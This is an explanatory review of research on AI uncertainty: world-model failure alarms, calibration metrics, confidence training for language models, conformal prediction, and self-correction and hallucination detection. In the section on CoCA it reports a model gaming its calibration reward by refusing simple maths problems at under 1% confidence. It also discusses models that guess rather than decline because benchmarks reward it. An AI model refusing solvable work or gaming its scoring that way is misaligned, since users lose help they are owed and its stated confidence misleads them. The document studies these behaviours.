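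They also replaced the actions in imagined episodes with random ones. Doubt rose by a factor of 1.15 to 5.62, more than any competing signal, though in one case the next-highest signal rose by a factor of 1.14. In a simulated running task, doubt raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls, a median of four steps ahead, but this count doesn't measure false alarms.

Trust is less clearly useful for deciding which imagined steps to discard. On three control tasks, discarding the latest steps removed as much error as discarding the least trusted ones, because errors grow as an episode goes on. But among steps equally far into an episode, discarding the least trusted fifth removed up to 23% of the error.

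Wen and colleagues also let the agent act on its uncertainty. They repainted part of a dead end without moving any walls and ran the same agent through it twice. With a rule that made it turn around when uncertainty stayed high, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps. Without the rule, it circled in the dead end and took 362 steps. This is a single case, and turning around was the right choice anyway because the room was a dead end. If the goal had been behind the repainted walls, the rule might have delayed the agent by making it turn back from a harmless change in appearance.

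### Detecting failures of a two-armed robot

Uncertainty can also signal failures while a robot works. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that a technician controls remotely to handle cables in a data centre. Most of its failures were dropped cables.

The researchers trained a world model only on successful runs. It uses recent camera images, joint readings and actions to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state. The average standard deviation is the uncertainty score. It often grew on unfamiliar inputs, although standard deviations of this kind normally describe chance and are not guaranteed to do so. The researchers smoothed the score over time, took its maximum for each run, and used conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold from other successful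 runs.

The data consisted of 83 successful runs for training and validation, 7 for setting the threshold, and 7 successful and 9 failed runs for testing. Over 32 random splits of the successful runs, the detector correctly classified an average of 92.0% of test runs, including 95.1% of the failures and 87.9% of the successes. The best competing detector caught 91.3% of the failures, which is a difference of only about a third of one run out of the nine failed runs.

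The uncertainty score also did better than the world model's prediction error, which classified 87.9% of runs correctly. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can match the outcome by luck even when the situation is abnormal. In one recording, uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data.

In a separate simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the researchers recoloured the block orange or green in some runs and halved or removed its friction in others. Uncertainty scores were generally higher for all four changes than for normal runs. The friction changes are the closest of these experiments to black ice. But the model receives a history of recent movements, so it can detect low friction from the way the block has just slid. A car with such a model might get a warning after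 it began to skid, but not from the look of the road ahead.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may trigger false alarms. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate also assumes that new successful runs are statistically interchangeable with those used to set the threshold, which may stop being true as equipment wears or conditions change.

### Do the models know when they don't know?

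The answer depends on what counts as not knowing. In these tests, nearly every change left some trace in what the model received:

| Experiment | What changed | Where the change could show |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Background, lighting, clutter, target object, look of the gripper | In the starting image |
| Wen and colleagues | New room, repainted walls | In the camera images |
| Wen and colleagues | Random actions | In the actions given to the model |
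| Ward and colleagues | Colour of the block | In the camera images |
| Ward and colleagues | Friction of the block | In its recent movement |

The results suggest that a model's uncertainty can rise when its input differs from its training data, and that training the model specifically to do this helps. They are weaker evidence about how large the model's errors will be, since an unfamiliar wall colour can raise uncertainty as much as an unfamiliar room. None of these tests hid a change in physics in a familiar-looking scene and then measured uncertainty before the robot or agent acted.

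If the icy road looks exactly like a dry one, the model computes the same uncertainty for both because it receives the same input, so the outcome of such a test is predictable. Training can only make that uncertainty low for both roads or high for both. If one in ten of these identical-looking roads were icy and the model warned about every road, nine out of ten warnings would be about dry roads.

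## Calibration and whether it carries over to new situations

A model that cannot tell icy roads from dry ones could still state a 10% chance of ice on every road. If one road in ten is icy, that figure is right on average, although it gives no hint about which roads are icy. Statisticians call this property calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right:

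P(right | confidence = p) = p.

### An average over many answers

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

ECE = sum over groups g of (n_g / n) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

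where n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.06, and 70 of the 100 answers are right. A second model could give the same answers and state 70% confidence every time. All its answers would fall into one group with 70% accuracy, so its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones.

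AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.65, while the one that always states 70% has 0.5, the same as guessing. A model that stated 95% whenever it was right and 85% whenever it was wrong would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but a poor ECE of 0.29. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. It is 0.198 for the model in the table and 0.210 for the one that always states 70%.

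A user who can recheck only ten of a hundred answers needs confidence scores that discriminate between right and wrong answers. A car that should slow down whenever the chance of ice exceeds 5% also needs calibration, because it compares the estimated probability with a fixed threshold.

Real models sometimes behave like the one that always states 70%. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train language models to state their confidence. One model with 30 billion parameters reached an ECE of 0.023 on maths problems, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.508. It got 83% of the answers right and apparently stated nearly the same confidence every time.

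### Why the average moves

Questions that a model answers with the same confidence can differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence are about large cities and half are about villages. If it gets 95% of the city questions and 65% of the village questions right, it is calibrated at 80%. If new users ask only about villages, it still states 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time, even though it answers each kind of question as well as before. For a kind of question that never came up during calibration, its accuracy could be anything.

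In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Llama3-8B, a language model. They trained it further on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, then tested it on three other multiple-choice sets. SciQ, also about science, was a mild shift, and CommonsenseQA, about everyday knowledge, was the largest of the three.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with their method |
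|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | 0.125 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. In the first three columns, that sum falls only from 99% on ARC-Easy to 97% on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy falls by 21 points, so the model is hardly less confident on the harder questions.

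Xie and colleagues also found that calibration is usually best early in training and then deteriorates while accuracy barely improves. Their method keeps a copy of the early model and penalises the later model when its predictions differ from the copy's. The method halved the ECE on CommonsenseQA but left it about seven times as high as on ARC-Easy.

Calibrating on familiar data can even make things worse on unfamiliar data. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles to predict material properties, leaving out every compound that contained a certain element. Leaving out iron produced a mild shift. One network's average error in predicting formation energy was 0.037 eV per atom on familiar compounds and 0.064 on those with iron. Leaving out fluorine produced a severe shift, with an average error of 0.036 on familiar compounds and 1.091 on those with fluorine.

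The researchers then adjusted the uncertainty estimates to match the errors on familiar compounds and applied the same adjustment to the unfamiliar ones. The adjusted estimates fitted the unfamiliar compounds better than the original estimates in some cases and worse in others.

Calibrating an ensemble on familiar compounds can make its error bars better or worse on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the bars are twice as wide as they should be on familiar compounds. Calibration halves them, but they need to be wider for fluorine compounds, where the errors are 30 times as large. If the bars start out too narrow, calibration widens them, which helps on both kinds of compounds, though a correction learned from the small errors may be far too weak for the large ones.

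Dale and colleagues also used the uncertainty estimates to choose which unfamiliar compounds to add to the training data. For formation energy, choosing the most uncertain fluorine compounds worked no better than choosing at random until they had added a fifth of those available, whether or not they had calibrated the estimates.

### Training a language model to state its confidence

Language models that have not been trained to state their confidence tend to greatly overstate it. In *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small model got 14% of maths problems right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77, so its average confidence was about 90%.

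Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence twice, before it reasons about a question and after it has answered. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. Before it starts, it has no way to tell which attempts will succeed, so the right confidence is 75% in all eight. Afterwards, it has its reasoning and its answer to go on, and the ideal confidence is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. CALIBER gives each stated confidence p a reward of 1 − (p − t)², where t is the target, and also rewards the model for a right answer.

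They trained on 30,000 maths problems and tested on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (trivia questions), and SimpleQA (short factual questions that their models almost always got wrong). The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's confidence after answering. The last column is for the same model trained only to answer correctly.

| Test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE without confidence training |
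|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (familiar) | 82% | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.162 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.731 | 0.025 | 0.400 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.857 | 0.111 | 0.418 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.673 | 0.399 | 0.942 |

The result on GPQA is impressive because the model's stated confidence fell along with its accuracy, which was 24 points lower than on maths. GPQA and TriviaQA were moderate shifts: the subjects were new, but the model could still answer more than half the questions. SimpleQA was a severe shift, where the model got only 5% of answers right but stated an average confidence of about 45%. Stating 5% on every question would have improved the trained model's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.05, but choosing that figure would have required grading some answers first.

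Calibration also carried over better than discrimination in one case. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.093 on GPQA but an AUROC of only 0.585. Its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer was a poor guide to whether that answer was correct.

Matching each confidence estimate to its own target seems to matter most in new domains. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three new tests for both models, including from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA for the larger one. They suggest that estimating success from the question alone teaches the model to use cues about the question's subject and difficulty. Reasoning changed the confidence only a little. On the new tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when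 it was wrong.

Li, Wu and colleagues have the model state its confidence only before it answers, which takes about 10 tokens. Sampling many answers and counting how many agree took between about 1,700 and 9,500 tokens. Their method, CoCA, rewards the words stating the confidence for calibration and the words of the answer for correctness. They too trained on maths, then tested on writing code and answering factual questions, both large changes of task.

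They compared CoCA with a probe that predicts from the model's hidden states (its internal activations) whether it will answer correctly. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Confidence from | Measure | Maths (familiar) | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | ECE | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Probe | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CoCA | ECE | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
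| CoCA | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

On maths, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than CoCA did, but it lost that advantage on both new tasks. A shift can also make confidence much too low, as it did on code. The model got 77% of the coding tasks right, so the probe could have an ECE of 0.71 only if it gave most answers very low confidence. On factual questions, the probe was slightly better calibrated than CoCA.

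The probe was trained on a fixed record of which maths problems the model had solved. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that predictors trained on such records tend to learn superficial signs of difficulty. Signs that identify hard equations may not identify hard programming tasks.

CoCA also has weaknesses. When the researchers trained a model first for correctness and then only for calibration, it began to refuse simple maths problems while stating a confidence of less than 1%. These responses were extremely well calibrated, since a refusal is never correct, but they were useless. Finlay and colleagues also tried a simplified version of CoCA that applied all rewards to the whole response, and the larger model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.495. When Li, Wu and colleagues made the same simplification, AUROC on code fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Whether confidence training carries over seems to depend on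 such details, and testing it in a new domain requires correct answers from that domain.

### Calibrating without right answers

Correct answers are often unavailable in a new domain, so some methods calibrate confidence using a substitute. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) have a model answer each question twice and record whether the two answers match. They then group questions whose first answers had similar scores, such as the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote. If the second answer matched the first for 75% of the questions in a group, later answers with a similar score get a confidence of 75%. After calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

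Across 36 combinations of models and datasets without a shift, rescaling the score reduced ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. AUROC stayed at about 0.65, because rescaling adds no information about which answers are wrong. A second version first learns a better score from the model's hidden states. When that score was trained on five answers per question, AUROC rose to 0.71 and ECE was 0.084.

Zollo and colleagues then calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another. The last column shows the second version, with only two answers per question:

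| Change between calibration and test | ECE uncorrected | ECE, word probabilities rescaled | ECE, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of maths problems | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Set of maths problems | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Set of factual questions | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

These shifts were fairly mild because the task stayed the same, but rescaling still made calibration worse when the set of maths problems changed. The method's mathematical guarantee does not hold under a shift, and it covers whether the model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. A driving model that predicts 14 m every time it is shown an icy road is perfectly consistent, but its prediction could still be wrong.

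*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier version of a model to estimate confidence in the model's answers. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model, and then goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Post-training tends to make the model overconfident, so Tan and colleagues give the finished model's answers to the base model and use the average probability it assigns to the words in each answer as the confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031. Another version, which needs less computation, translates the finished model's hidden states into those of the base model.

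The researchers compared the lower-compute version with temperature scaling, a standard correction that needs labelled answers. It divides a model's raw outputs by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. With two options and T = 2, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The value of T that fits one dataset reflects how overconfident the model was on that dataset. When the researchers moved Llama 3.1 8B between four sets of factual questions, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by an average of 0.089, while their own method's ECE barely changed.

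A stable ECE can still be high. On two of the datasets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the base models' confidence had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.32, and temperature scaling with labels from the same dataset did much better. The approach may also fail for models that reason at length. Tan and colleagues did not study such models, but Zollo and colleagues did, and found that base-model confidence was poorly calibrated for them.

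### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some false answers result from how a base model learns, and that these errors persist because of how developers grade models.

The first part of the argument turns writing into classification. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. They prove that

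share of false output ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures a form of miscalibration that is normally small in base models. For birthdays, the ratio of true to false statements is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the classifier makes many errors on dates that the training data rarely mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

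Post-training could teach a model to avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests graded this way.

Suppose model A answers 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly and declines the other 400. Model B gives the same 600 answers and guesses the rest, getting 40 of them right. B wins by 640 points to 600, although it has also given 360 false answers. If each wrong answer costs a point, A keeps its 600 points and B drops to 280. In general, when a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with a chance p of being right is worth

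p − k · (1 − p)

points on average. This is positive if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, every guess pays. With a penalty of one point, a guess pays only above 50%, and with nine points only above 90%. A penalty therefore makes good confidence estimates valuable to the model's score.

One result from Finlay and colleagues fits this argument. When they trained their smaller model only to answer correctly, its accuracy on maths rose from 76% to 79%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.64 to 0.50. On GPQA, its ECE rose from 0.42 to 0.61.

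Kalai and colleagues don't think a few extra tests for false answers will help much while the main tests reward guessing, so they want to change how the main tests are scored. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis already has a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test first appeared, with the best scoring 13.

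Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis launched a harder version in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon does not answer correctly, it answers 11% wrongly, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.1 is nine points ahead on accuracy alone, but Gemini 4 Carbon is eight points ahead with the penalty for wrong answers.

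But a model can easily achieve a low rate of wrong answers without knowing much. On the older version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of answering wrongly when it should have declined. The questions also come from academic and industry sources, so the test measures how well models decline when they lack a recorded fact, but not how they behave when the world has changed since anyone recorded it.

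### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a stated confidence with a range of answers and guarantees how often the range contains the truth. It works with any finished model, but it needs past cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. For braking distances, it could work like this:

1. Take 99 past stops and calculate the error of the model's prediction for each.
2. Sort the errors by size, ignoring their signs.
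3. To cover 90% of new cases, take the 90th smallest error as the margin. Suppose it is 0.6 m.
4. On a new road, where the model predicts 14 m, report a range from 13.4 m to 14.6 m.

With n past cases and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up. The range then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof assumes only that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, which gets wide ranges because its past errors are large.

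But the 90% is an average over all cases, so the range can fail in every case of one kind. Suppose 5% of both past and new stops are on ice that looks like dry asphalt. The range then contains the true distance on about 95% of dry roads and on no icy roads. Since 95% of 95% is about 90%, the guarantee still holds. For 99% coverage, the margin would be the largest of the 99 past errors. If those include an icy stop, the margin would be 84 m, and the range on every road, dry or icy, would be 0 to 98 m.

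If half the roads then become icy in winter, old and new cases are no longer exchangeable, and the 90% range covers only about 47% of new stops. Reweighting the past cases can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. An increase in hidden ice changes that relation, so it is not a covariate shift.

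A recognisable kind of case, such as fresh snow, can have its own margin, calculated only from past stops on snow. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine such stops. With eight, k would be 9, but there would be only eight errors to choose from. The same formula limits the robot alarm of Ward and colleagues. Its threshold comes from seven successful runs, so it can guarantee a correct verdict on at most 7/8 (87.5%) of new successful runs. If no car has ever braked on a kind of road, there are no past errors to calculate a margin from. Even conformal methods that adjust the margin as errors occur have to observe some errors first.

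## Self-review by language models

A language model can review an answer even when it has no past errors to learn from. Suppose it calculates the braking distance from 50 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but forgets to convert the speed to metres per second and answers 182 m. If it rechecks the calculation, it may notice the mistake and correct the answer to 14 m. But if the road is icy and the question gives the friction coefficient of dry asphalt, the review will confirm 14 m, which is too short.

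### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A review without new information can only add computation. This helps most when the question itself determines the answer and checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is an extreme case. A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, and each clause must contain at least one true item:

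(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) and (not A or B).

Of the eight possible assignments, only one works: A is false, B is true and C is false. With 30 variables there are more than a billion assignments, and no known method finds a solution quickly in every case. But to check a proposed solution, a model only has to read each clause. If it proposes that A and C are true and B is false, the first three clauses hold and the fourth fails. The model can then reject its answer, even though it hasn't yet found the right one.

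*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument about chains of deductions. Checking a proof only requires a model to judge whether the proposed steps are valid, while writing one requires it to find a sequence of steps that leads to the conclusion.

Suppose someone asks the model when a small town opened its first library. The model can't calculate the date from the question, so it must have learned it in training. If it answers 1903, it has to check that date against the same memory that produced it. It might detect the error, but only if it has also learned that the town was founded in 1910.

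### Early tests found little benefit

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this on grade-school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models answered each question, looked for problems in their answer, and then answered again.

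| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 | Maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 | Everyday knowledge | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies reported gains from self-review because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never changed a right answer, and it got another try whenever it was wrong. Under this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

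Without such help, a review has to fix more answers than it spoils. If a share a of the first answers is right, and the review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) · f − a · b.

If a model is right 95% of the time and reviewing its answers makes 2% of the right ones wrong, the review must fix more than 38% of the wrong ones to improve accuracy.

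Huang and colleagues also found that some gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In an earlier study, self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67 on a task where the model had to write a text that included certain concepts. But the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 82 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.

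A year later, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except in tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. One such task is to list politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Another is the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. The survey found that models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, for instance from a program that ran their code, but had trouble producing such feedback themselves.

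### Newer models and easier checks

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on tasks chosen because a second look might help. For SAT, the model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer in a single step. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model wrote a separate critique before revising. The table shows accuracy before and after the review, with an asterisk marking each statistically significant gain.

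| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0%* | 17.0% → 25.7%* | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6%* | 28.8% → 31.9%* | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7%* | 35.3% → 47.0%* | 39.0% → 42.8%* | 13.5% → 20.0%* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9%* | 38.2% → 43.4%* | 42.0% → 47.8%* | 16.5% → 23.5%* |
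| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100%* | 80.9% → 82.3%* | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

"Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last, because Google withdrew the preview during the study.

On SAT, the review rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 60.68% to 82.91%, and only one of the 234 formulas went from right to wrong. Mistral Large had the highest rate of such changes, at 2.1% of all formulas. On the other tests in the table, the rate reached 13.25% of all questions.

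These rates look more serious as a share of the answers that were initially right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11% of the questions right. When it reviewed its answers, it changed more than three quarters of those to wrong ones. It also corrected a slightly larger number of wrong answers, so accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The model seems to have been guessing again more than finding errors.

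The SAT gains may also be partly due to differences between the prompts. The review prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked for an assignment that satisfied them all. By the standard of Huang and colleagues, a fair test would include the more detailed instruction in the first prompt too. The result is good evidence that checking the clauses helps, but weaker evidence that the check has to be a separate step.

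To find out which tasks benefit, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the 23 BBEH tasks by how easy their answers are to verify. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with these ratings and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning a task requires. Performance on movie recommendations, which scored low on both, fell by 4.3 points.

The gains were only loosely related to how easy a task was to verify. The task rated easiest to verify, finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning about a sequence of brackets, gained 3.1 points. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, although the raters placed them below the middle for ease of verification. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation between gain and ease of verification was 0.13.

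Review can also make answers worse on tasks with no clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on review in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

How a model reviews its answers also matters. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. On the science questions in GPQA, a method that breaks the check into smaller questions raised average accuracy from 19% to 37%. GPQA has four options per question, so the starting accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, and a flawed first attempt may explain part of the gain. Another method, tested without the outside tools it was designed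 to use, lowered accuracy on grade-school maths from 86% to 68%.

### Detecting an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct an answer because it doesn't detect the error, looks for it in the wrong place, or finds it but can't fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested detection, location and correction separately on 500 of the more complex problems in a set of grade-school maths questions. Each model reviewed only its own wrong solutions. For the results in the last column, it also received its own hint about where the error was.

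| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, so it must have fixed some by solving the problem again. Two models did worse with hints, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong step. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with them and five without.

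The most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while DeepSeek-Chat more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. But the models classified these errors themselves, and a model that has misunderstood a problem may also misjudge what went wrong.

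The finding rests on five corrections out of 30 errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the results of both other models. The few problems the best model gets wrong are also probably harder than those a weaker model gets wrong, so DeepSeek-Chat could be as good as the other models at correcting errors on any given problem and still correct a smaller share of its own. Li tested only wrong solutions, so the detection rates don't account for false alarms, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

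The models tested were old by 2026, and Stav and colleagues' results suggest that the relationship between a model's accuracy and the share of its errors it fixes depends on the task. On the open BBEH questions, Gemini Pro was the most accurate model but fixed the smallest share of its errors, about 9%, compared with 14% to 24% for the others. On SAT, it was again the most accurate but fixed all seven of its errors, while the others fixed between 50% and 74%.

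### Training a model to check

*Variation in Verification* (2025) recommends studying verification as an ability of its own, not just as a by-product of answering. Some models can verify their own solutions to very hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to open-ended maths problems. On nearly all the problems, the share of steps on which they agreed with human annotators was higher than the share of steps they got right. A model that approved every step would have made these two shares equal, so these models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

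Training can greatly improve a model's ability to detect errors. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to mark the wrong passages in another model's maths solutions. They gave it a score out of 100 that combined the share of wrong text it marked with the share of marked text that was wrong. On one set of maths problems, training raised its score from 10 to 64. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times as large, scored 55 without this training.

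The trained detector also raised more false alarms. It marked about 5% of the text in flawless solutions, up from 1% before training, and 11% on problems from a 2025 competition. It was not checking its own work, and it had learned to recognize errors from the judgements of larger models.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model learned to judge its own answers through training that compared its verdicts with reference answers. It also became better at solving problems, even when it practised only judging. This kind of training needs problems with known answers. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* tries to avoid that requirement by drawing training signals from the gap between checking an answer and finding one, which limits the approach to tasks where such a gap exists.

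### Asking the same question again

For questions that depend on memory, a model can answer several times and compare the results. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer that the model hasn't learned well is likely to change between attempts. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives most of the probability to "footballer", because Messi appears often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model may pick a different one each time.

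SelfCheckGPT takes a text the model has written and has the model answer the same request 20 more times. In one version, a language model then judges whether each new text supports a given sentence in the original. The sentence's score is the share of new texts that don't support it. If 18 of the 20 don't mention that John Smith was a carpenter, the score is 0.9, and the claim is probably invented. The researchers tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style articles by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences contained errors. It detected false sentences better than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words.

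Two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

H = −sum over groups g of p_g · log₂ p_g,

where p_g is the probability of group g, which one can estimate as its share of the answers. If ten answers all name Paris in different words, H is 0. If five give 1903 as the year the library opened and five give 1905, H is 1. If all ten give different years, H is 3.3.

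Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The method sometimes makes mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service once as "1998" and twice as "1 October 1998", the method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

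Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it has learned a common misconception. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 of its additional answers, and compared them with errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of factual questions.

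| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

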